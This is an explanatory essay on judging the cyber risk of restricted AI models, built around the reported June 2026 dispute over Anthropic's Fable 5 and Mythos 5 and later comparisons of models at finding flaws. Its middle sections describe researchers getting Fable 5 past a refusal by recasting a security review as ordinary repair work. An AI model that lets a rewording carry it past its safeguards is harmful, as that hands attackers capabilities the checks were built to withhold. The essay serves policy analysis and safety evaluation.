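# Judging the cyber risk of a restricted AI model when similar tools are public and in professional use

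## The argument and the terms it uses

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to withdraw its new model Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. The government objected to Fable 5's ability to find security flaws in software. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that this ability was "widely available from other models" and that people who defend computer systems use it every day.

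Both are general-purpose models. The same system can draft a letter, write a program or check someone else's program for mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. A model that can find such mistakes is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. A restricted model is one whose full cyber abilities the public cannot get because the developer vets users, safeguards block certain requests or the law forbids wider access. Only about 50 companies and organisations got access to Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, in April 2026, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, an NPR report.

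Anthropic's reply is open to any developer in the same position. As an argument it looks like this:

- **Premise 1:** Public models can do the same thing.
- **Premise 2:** Professionals routinely use this ability for defence.
- **Conclusion:** The restricted model adds little risk, so restricting it costs more than it saves.

The company came closest to stating the conclusion outright when it called the risks of Fable 5, with its protections on, "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

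Premise 1 concerns what attackers would use if the restricted model were unavailable, and how much worse that substitute would be. Experiments can test this by giving several models the same flawed program and comparing the results. Premise 2 concerns the model's benefits, which such experiments don't measure. That evidence has to come from workplaces, for example from counts of flaws that security teams fixed with the model's help and would otherwise have missed. Heavy professional use cannot make up for a missing comparison between models, because a tool that every bank uses daily could still help a ransomware gang more than any tool it has had before.

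Even if both premises are accepted, someone still has to weigh the costs against the savings before concluding that one "costs more than it saves." *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for judging how much misuse a released model adds. The paper warns that the method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risk.

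The premises are also in tension. If public models do the same thing, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can, and withdrawing Fable 5 does defenders little harm. Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security, reviewed the disputed evidence at Anthropic's request, and Fortune (2026) reported her view that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk. Defence improves, Moussouris wrote, "when defenders find the same bugs attackers find and fix them faster", and they need the best tools to do that. But if Fable 5 is the best tool, the other models are not full substitutes for it.

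Both premises can still be true if premise 1 is about the single behaviour that alarmed the government and premise 2 is about the whole model with all its uses. Anthropic's wording fits that reading, since it compared only the level of capability shown in one report. On that reading, though, premise 1 does not cover what else the model might do for someone who got past its protections.

### From a flaw to an attack

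"The same thing" is imprecise, because an attack has several steps and a model can be good at one and poor at the next. In an invented example, a print shop runs a program that accepts customers' photos over the web. Each photo file can carry a caption, and the program sets aside room for 64 characters. The file also records the caption's length, and the program copies that many characters without checking that they fit.

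*Finding.* Someone reads the code and notices the missing check. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not want. It is a zero-day as long as the program's maintainers do not know of it or have not yet fixed it.

*Confirming* a flaw means tracing the route from the customer's upload to the suspicious line. Many suspicious lines are harmless because an earlier part of the program rejects bad files before they get that far. When people report flaws without making this check, maintainers have to do it. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL, told NPR that his team received 185 reports in 2025, many of them evidently AI-written, and that fewer than 5% described real security problems.

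*Writing a proof of concept.* An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real. Here it would be a photo with a 5,000-character caption that crashes the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it.

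The overlong caption spills into neighbouring memory. To build a working exploit, one that does more than crash the program, the attacker must choose the spilled characters so that the program keeps running and carries out the attacker's instructions. Modern systems make this hard, for example by placing code at random locations, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what lies where. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way round this in Linux. The attacker first learns the layout through another flaw that allows reading memory, then uses the flaw that allows writing.

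*Chaining across a network.* The attacker seldom wants the photo server itself, but may use it to steal a password, move to the accounts computer and reach the customer database. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that real attacks string together dozens of steps on many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* tested the model's ability to carry out such attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network. The corporate range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Nobody was defending that network, so completing the range shows what a model can do against weak defences, but gives little evidence of what it can do against strong ones.

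*Fixing.* The maintainer adds a line that rejects captions over 64 characters, then uploads the 5,000-character photo again to see whether the program still crashes. Stenberg says that writing the fix is quick and that most of the time is spent agreeing that there is a problem. Every print shop then has to install the update. Until a shop does, the fix helps attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions will see the added length check and know where to look. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", and say that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from already-fixed flaws in software that users have not updated.

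The first half of this process is the same for a defender and an attacker. Both must find the missing check and confirm it, and both want the photo that crashes the program, which the defender uses to test a repair and the attacker uses to start building a weapon. Up to that point, they could type identical requests into a model. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that, because looking for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse, a company that monitors its model has trouble telling legitimate searches from malicious ones.

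Attack and defence are also hard to separate after a flaw is found. Defenders write working exploits too, to learn which flaws deserve attention first. Carlini and colleagues give an example from the operating system FreeBSD, where the model found a flaw similar to the caption bug, in which too much data goes into too small a space. From the source code alone, they might have expected a standard compiler defence to make the flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the defence did not apply. In a later note on its protections, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use". It says the work is part of security professionals' daily practice, but that Fable 5 should refuse it until the company can better tell who is asking.

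The step matters a great deal for premise 1, because someone who says "other models can do this" may be right about the crashing photo but wrong about the takeover. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploitation into 16 measurable capabilities, from reaching the faulty line to running any code the attacker chooses, because earlier tests had counted a crash as success. It gave models known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The eight public models routinely caused crashes but almost never managed to run their own code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) similarly found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, while earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

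### Compared with what

Whether a restricted model adds risk depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and models people could use without it. The baseline includes public AI models and older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of random input to see whether it crashes.

Baselines change over time, as Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked an AI model into finding it that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the company's draft scale would rate that as serious. Someone who gets the same output from a model today gains nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

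Uplift is how much better a person performs with a model than with the baseline. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial, where one group works with the model and another without; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety policy that defines uplift studies this way. Marginal risk is the expected harm a model adds to what would happen without it. It also depends on how many attackers use the model and how quickly their targets patch, so a large uplift for a few attackers whose targets all patch quickly might add little harm, while a modest uplift for thousands of criminals could add a lot.

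Open-weight models have a special place in the baseline because attackers keep access to whatever these models can do. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download, run and modify. As Kapoor and colleagues stress, its developer cannot recall copies or see how people use them. Users can also train away its refusals.

A fair test of premise 1 is a matched comparison, which gives several models the same task under the same conditions. The harness is the condition most likely to differ unnoticed. It is the software around a model that selects what the model looks at, gives it tools and checks its results. Carlini and colleagues used a fairly simple harness that puts the target program in an isolated environment and has the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a bug. Separate copies of the model then work on different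 files, starting with the most likely, and a final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention. The choice of harness can change the result. In one case that Lee and Brumley report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not get as far as running its own code under their plain set-up, but it did so on the same flaw inside OpenAI's own command-line tool.

### What a model can do and what users can get

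Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, but that Fable 5 offers no such unique offensive abilities. Both statements can be true because the first describes latent capability, meaning what a model could do without safeguards, and the second describes reachable capability, meaning what a given user can get from a model with its safeguards in place.

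Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring meant to stop misuse of a model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of behaviours and so brings the model's reachable capability much closer to its latent capability.

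Premise 1, as Anthropic used it, is a claim about reachable capability. Mythos 5's test scores are relevant to it only if a critic can also show that users of Fable 5 have a way to rech those abilities. With an open-weight model, there is little difference between what the model can do and what users can reach, because anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards.

### Why general-purpose models have these skills

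Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic did not set out to train it as a hacking tool. The caption bug suggests why general improvements would have this effect. To find the bug, a model has to notice where the code departs from what its author intended, which is ordinary debugging. The photo that triggers the crash is a test case like those programmers routinely write. Turning a crash into an exploit, or a foothold into control of a network, takes hours of running tools, reading error messages and trying again. Customers want the same persistence from a model that builds software unattended.

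The pace of progress is consistent with this account but does not prove it. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. For software engineering, the research group METR puts the doubling time at about 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

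As companies build better programming models, those models are likely to get better at finding flaws too, so the baseline rises even if nobody is trying to raise it. Premise 1 may be false of a model in the month of its release and true a year later, so any claim that it holds needs a date.

Anyone judging the cyber risk of a restricted model should take these questions in order. What exactly did the developer claim, and about which behaviour? Do other models perform the same task under the same conditions? How far behind the restricted model are they overall? What can users still do with the safeguards in place? What does professional use prove about the benefits? How much more can attackers do with the model than without it? Do the answers support releasing the model, limiting access to vetted users, or withdrawing it?

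## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

### From Mythos Preview to the shutdown

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software before criminals found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon was one of the 12 launch partners and that about 40 more American software companies followed.

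Trouble began when Anthropic expanded its list of organisations. The administration had approved the 111 names Anthropic gave it, many of them abroad, but the company then told officials that it had added about 50 others. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting, officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces the administration's first threat of export controls to a similar episode a couple of weeks before the dispute over Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat.

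On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, but a source close to the company gave Axios a weaker account, that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and nobody had objected. The first complaints were that the guardrails blocked too much. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported that security specialists were frustrated because they could not get routine work done.

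Meanwhile, Amazon researchers testing those guardrails found a way past them for one kind of task, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

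Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions.

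The order was an export control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A letter to Lutnick from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) describes this as apparently a significant new use of that law. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have wanted that. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model could not be out, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

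### What Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5

Amazon has not published the report, and its spokespeople have declined to confirm that the company tested Fable 5. Almost everything outsiders know about the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris.

Fable 5 had declined to do a security review, but the researchers got it to do the same work by presenting it as ordinary repair. They tried this on open-source software with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. "No new vulnerabilities in real code were discussed in this paper," Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic says Fable 5 identified a number of the vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

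The two accounts of that demonstration don't quite match. Anthropic says the model produced the code. Moussouris says people turned the model's output into scripts for testing repairs, through a manual process of several stages, and that such scripts could become a proof of concept. The two accounts may be describing different parts of the report. The difference affects estimates of what an attacker would gain, because a model that writes the proof of concept itself saves more skilled labour than one whose output a specialist has to rework. Neither account describes a working attack on a real system.

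Known and planted flaws are a sensible choice for testing a guardrail because the tester can check the answers and nobody gets hurt. They are much less useful for judging how dangerous the model behind the guardrail is. Someone had already found or planted every flaw in the set, so success could not show that Fable 5 finds flaws other tools miss. It also could not rule this out, because a strong model and a mediocre one may both pass an easy test.

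Few people have read the report. Amazon's researchers have, and so has Anthropic, which says it worked through the evidence with the government and Amazon in the second half of June. On 12 June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from officials, and it said it believed this report was behind the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. Anthropic chose her and supplied the copy. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An administration source dismissed her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether her description of the report is accurate. Nobody seems to have disputed that description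 in public, but others cannot check it against the document.

### The case that this was routine work

Anthropic's main defence is that the bypass produced little. In its statement of 12 June, the company described the flaws as previously known, minor and relatively simple, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported tests of several models, including older and smaller ones, to support this. Anthropic also argued that the government's standard was impossible to meet because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If regulators recalled every model with such a vulnerability, the company said, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

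Anthropic designed Fable 5 assuming that some jailbreaks would work. It aimed to keep each one narrow or make it very hard to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring. To make that possible, it kept customer data for 30 days, a policy it says lost it goodwill with customers. Before launch, its own staff, two governments' testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

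Moussouris goes further than the company, arguing that the behaviour in the report cannot meaningfully be fixed because a model has to recognise a flaw to repair it. A model that could not do what Fable 5 did for Amazon would be worse at repairing software and at checking that the repair worked. She adds that the same is true of every capable model, including foreign and open-weight ones that American export controls cannot reach. If she is right, the order called for Anthropic to remove a capability that defenders need, even though attackers can get it elsewhere.

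Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Over 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and nearly 150 by 16 June, when Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* appeared. The signatories included security staff and executives from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. They wrote that people could reproduce the disputed capability with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese model Kimi. They also asked the government to allow "appropriate time" to fix future problems, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*.

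According to Moussouris, her colleagues signed the letter without having read Amazon's paper. Stamos had at least spoken with the technical staff involved. The signatories can speak reliably about what they do with other models every week, and 150 signatures are better evidence of that than 40. But the other signatures add nothing to Moussouris's as evidence of what happened in Amazon's tests.

Stamos told Axios that the White House was alarmed because Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept. He said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which were restricted to vetted organisations, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous chains of attack. Users could not give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find all the security bugs, he said, and Amazon did not claim that they could.

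Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could build those chains, and Anthropic says the same of Mythos 5 in stronger terms. This is hard to reconcile with a passage in his own letter, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, which says that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" at it. The defence of Fable 5 is stronger without that broader claim, because it depends only on the narrower one that whatever sets Mythos 5 apart was out of reach of the people using Fable 5.

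### The administration's case

The administration has published very little of its reasoning. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest account in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials added to it in anonymous remarks to Axios. Their combined argument hardly depends on which flaws Amazon's researchers found.

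For two months Anthropic had described its Mythos models as too dangerous for the public, and according to Sacks it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. It then put the same underlying model on general sale behind guardrails, and said at launch that no guardrail was perfect. Within days a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted got past them. Sacks says officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he declined, and that they then imposed the controls "reluctantly". A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. But Anthropic left the model up until the order came, and an official who had just heard that the guardrail had failed could easily have taken a reply that the failure was minor as a refusal.

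On this view, the bypass is worrying even though it yielded only things people could get elsewhere. Thezvi, who rejects the argument, offers a good analogy for it, in which a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, and the keeper's problem is the cage rather than the flowers.

This argument is also a reply to premise 1, that public models can do the same thing. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If Fable 5's guardrails failed completely, an attacker would have something close to Mythos 5, whereas the same failure in GPT-5.5 would give the attacker GPT-5.5 without guardrails. Comparing what each model did on Amazon's flaws does not measure that difference.

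The same reply weakens Anthropic's warning about halting the whole industry. The official wanted government review for models at the level of Mythos or above, and in June the administration believed only Anthropic had such models. The warning still has some force because rivals will reach that level, and if any bypass is then grounds for withdrawal, no developer could keep selling its strongest model to the public.

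The administration has little support for inferring from one bypass that Fable 5's safeguards might fail altogether. Amazon's finding is some evidence for this. Fable 5 refused a request in one form and did much the same work when asked in another, so the safeguards were responding partly to wording. An attacker might hope that rewording would work on more harmful requests too. However, testers spent thousands of hours trying to cause a broad failure and did not succeed. Anthropic had also deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, which puts the line between allowed and blocked among mild requests, so a bypass there is to be expected.

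Thezvi proposed an experiment that would have given the two sides better evidence than their statements did. Testers would choose real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would give it to people who did not know where the flaw was, have them use Amazon's technique on Fable 5, and compare their results with those of others using the public models. If the Fable 5 group did better, that would mean the bypass reaches abilities that should not have been available in the public version. If it did no better, that would mean this particular bypass is harmless, though another might not be.

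Jailbreak fears may not have been the only reason for the order. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, again summarising The Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo, drawing on the same reporting, calls Amazon's findings the last straw. A second motive would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since only vetted partners could use that model and nobody had complained about its lighter safeguards. Sacks denied that the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic had played any part.

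The order is therefore poor evidence for or against premise 1. The letter gave no technical finding, so the order doesn't show what officials thought Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 could not. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none.

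### Better than any other model, yet nothing unique

Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 is better than every other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing unique. The claims are compatible, because the first is about latent capability and the second is about the safeguards, but together they were easy for critics to attack. The second claim is also no more reliable than the safeguards. Anthropic can make it about the jailbreaks found so far, but not about the universal jailbreak it expects someone to find eventually.

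It is harder to say whether Amazon's results from Fable 5 were within Anthropic's own limits, which the company published only after the dispute, in a note on its safeguards. Under those limits, Fable 5 should fix simple or already identified flaws, but it should not find flaws that other widely available models would miss or generate exploits automatically. Most of the Amazon results were permitted, at least if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The demonstration exploit is harder to reconcile with the limits, because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse exploit development. Yet the company called the episode routine defensive work and pointed out that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

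The two descriptions can both be true if one is about the type of act and the other about its difficulty. On that reading, Fable 5 should refuse to write exploits, but this one was so easy that refusing would have protected nobody. That position is reasonable, but it concedes to the administration that the guardrail let through a type of act it was meant to stop. The failure is trivial only if Anthropic judges it by difficulty, and a classifier has to decide on each request without testing whether rival models could do the same thing.

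### Whether it was a bypass at all

Moussouris writes of the technique, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Whittaker (2026), in the TechCrunch article *The US government’s Anthropic models ban was never about an AI jailbreak*, uses the term in his own description of her post, writing that it "described how the researchers triggered the guardrail bypass". The sentences he quotes from her do not contain the phrase, so the article does not show her contradicting herself.

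Her own wording is less consistent than the denial suggests. The same blog post opens by calling the document a paper on "guardrail bypass techniques". Two days earlier she had told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" and use the stronger model behind them to find flaws. She may have meant only that this was the researchers' aim and the paper's subject, and that they fell short. In context, her denial concerns defenders, who need a model to repair flaws, explain the repair and test it. She is saying that a model that does those things is working as intended.

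Anthropic's position also changed. On the day of the order, its officials told the administration that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June the company was writing of "the reported bypass" and had trained a new classifier to stop it. It also explained why "bypass" is ambiguous here. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones, and it calls this extra band of blocked requests a safety margin. According to the company, Amazon's technique only got through requests within that margin.

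The researchers got past a guardrail, in that they obtained something Fable 5 had first refused to give them. As far as anyone has shown, they did not reach what the guardrail was meant to protect. Sacks's argument depends only on the first fact, while Moussouris's conclusion that the response was out of proportion depends only on the second. Much of the public quarrel over the word "jailbreak" arose because people were thinking of one fact while answering people who were thinking of the other.

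### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, and they met Commerce Department officials on the Monday. By Tuesday, Herrera and Nolan report, the talks had reached an impasse. The first change came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. If the jailbreak was the whole concern, it is odd that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, because they could approve Mythos 5's users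 by name but could not do that for the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Anthropic still had to work out wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the few cases that get through, the model may give too little information to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%, which is not what the company wrote. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of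 getting through at least once, compared with about 10% if 99.9% failed. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring should detect a hundred of them. The figure also does not cover other techniques.

The new classifier also causes more false alarms for defenders. Anthropic admits that it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and says it will refine the classifier. Moussouris had predicted roughly this when she wrote that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defence.

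The fix does little to stop anyone from obtaining Amazon's particular results. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards intervene, the user could get much the same answer. The fix does close one known route to the stronger model, which is what the administration had asked for.

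The settlement also involved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is fair, the government's specialists thought well even of the safeguards that had prompted the order. However, Anthropic is the only source for this claim, and CAISI may not be free to confirm it. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

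In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports these commitments from a copy of Lutnick's letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

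The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet these obligations or if circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The reported terms do not specify a level of capability or a kind of jailbreak that would count as such a change.

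## Testing whether other models can do the same task

Anthropic claims that public models can repeat what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. Testing the models on the same task under the same conditions could settle whether this is true. Most of the effort goes into keeping the conditions equal, because small differences can determine the result.

### What has to match

To test whether a public model finds the missing length check in the print shop's photo server as reliably as a restricted model does, a tester has to give both models the same code and the same hints. If the restricted model has to search all 400 files of the server while the public model gets only the function that copies captions, the public model has a much easier job. It also has an easier job if the restricted model is asked only to look for security problems while the public model is asked to check whether a caption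 can be too long for the memory set aside for it, because that request gives away nearly the whole answer.

Tools matter because a model can test its guesses if it can run the server and upload photos, but not if it can only read the code. Budgets matter because finding a flaw is partly luck. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. A rival team that spends $50 and finds nothing has therefore learned very little about its model.

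A model can also give different answers to the same question. If it finds a certain flaw in one run out of 100, a tester has a 3% chance of finding the flaw with three runs and a 95% chance with 300. Testers therefore need to repeat each test and publish the success rate.

The tester should also give both models the repaired server, because a model that reports an overflow in everything it reads would get a perfect score on the flawed version.

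Unequal scoring can also spoil the comparison. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one type of flaw, in which a program shows users other people's records if they change an ID number. But Semgrep, which sells code scanners, had an AI model judge Mythos's answers and used mechanical matching for the other models' answers. Mythos was also set up to look for many types of flaw at once. The ranking therefore can't show whether Mythos is mediocre at this task.

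### Anthropic's own test

While its two models were offline in June, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in the Amazon report. It says that Fable 5 found nothing in that code that weaker models could not also find, and names Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among them. It also says that all eight models it tried on the single demonstration exploit could produce what Fable 5 had produced. These were Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration must have been easy.

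Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had a strong interest in this result. It did not publish the prompts, the hints, the harness, the number of runs or the number of false alarms. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether a model that "could" do the task succeeds every time or once in fifty tries. Anthropic names three models that found the flaws and eight that wrote the demonstration, but it doesn't say whether the other five also found the flaws. Haiku 4.5 may have written its exploit after someone showed it where the flaw was.

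Still, the claim is modest, and a false one would have been risky because Amazon and the government both had the report and could easily have repeated the test. Hints are also less of a worry here than in the studies below. Fable 5 was working on code that Amazon's researchers had picked, so a rival model given the same code and prompts would face the same task. The result is probably right about the Amazon report, but outsiders can't confirm it.

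### Small models and isolated code

The best-known public test came two months earlier and concerned Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Stanislav Fort gave two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, so it competes with any model that does the same.

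To test the FreeBSD flaw, which resembles the caption bug, Fort gave each model just the faulty function, explaining what it does and that the length value it uses comes from a network packet. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

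The same eight models varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw. The flaw depends on how the code compares very large numbers that wrap round to zero, like a car's odometer, and Fort's prompts included a hint to consider wraparound. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family as the smallest one tested, worked out the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Fort graded the other six between B+ and F. Qwen3 32B got the F because it called the OpenBSD code robust, though it had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical.

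Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a third result. A reader, Chase Brower, had given GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model had reported a vulnerability anyway. Fort ran six models three times each on both the old and repaired versions. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right twice, and Mistral's programming model Codestral was right once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time, usually because they treated the length as possibly negative, which its data type does not allow.

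This changes how to interpret the perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models flagged both versions in every run, so a user could not tell from their alerts whether the flaw was present. Their explanations of the old code were often accurate, which deserves some credit, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not have distinguished the accurate explanations from the invented ones.

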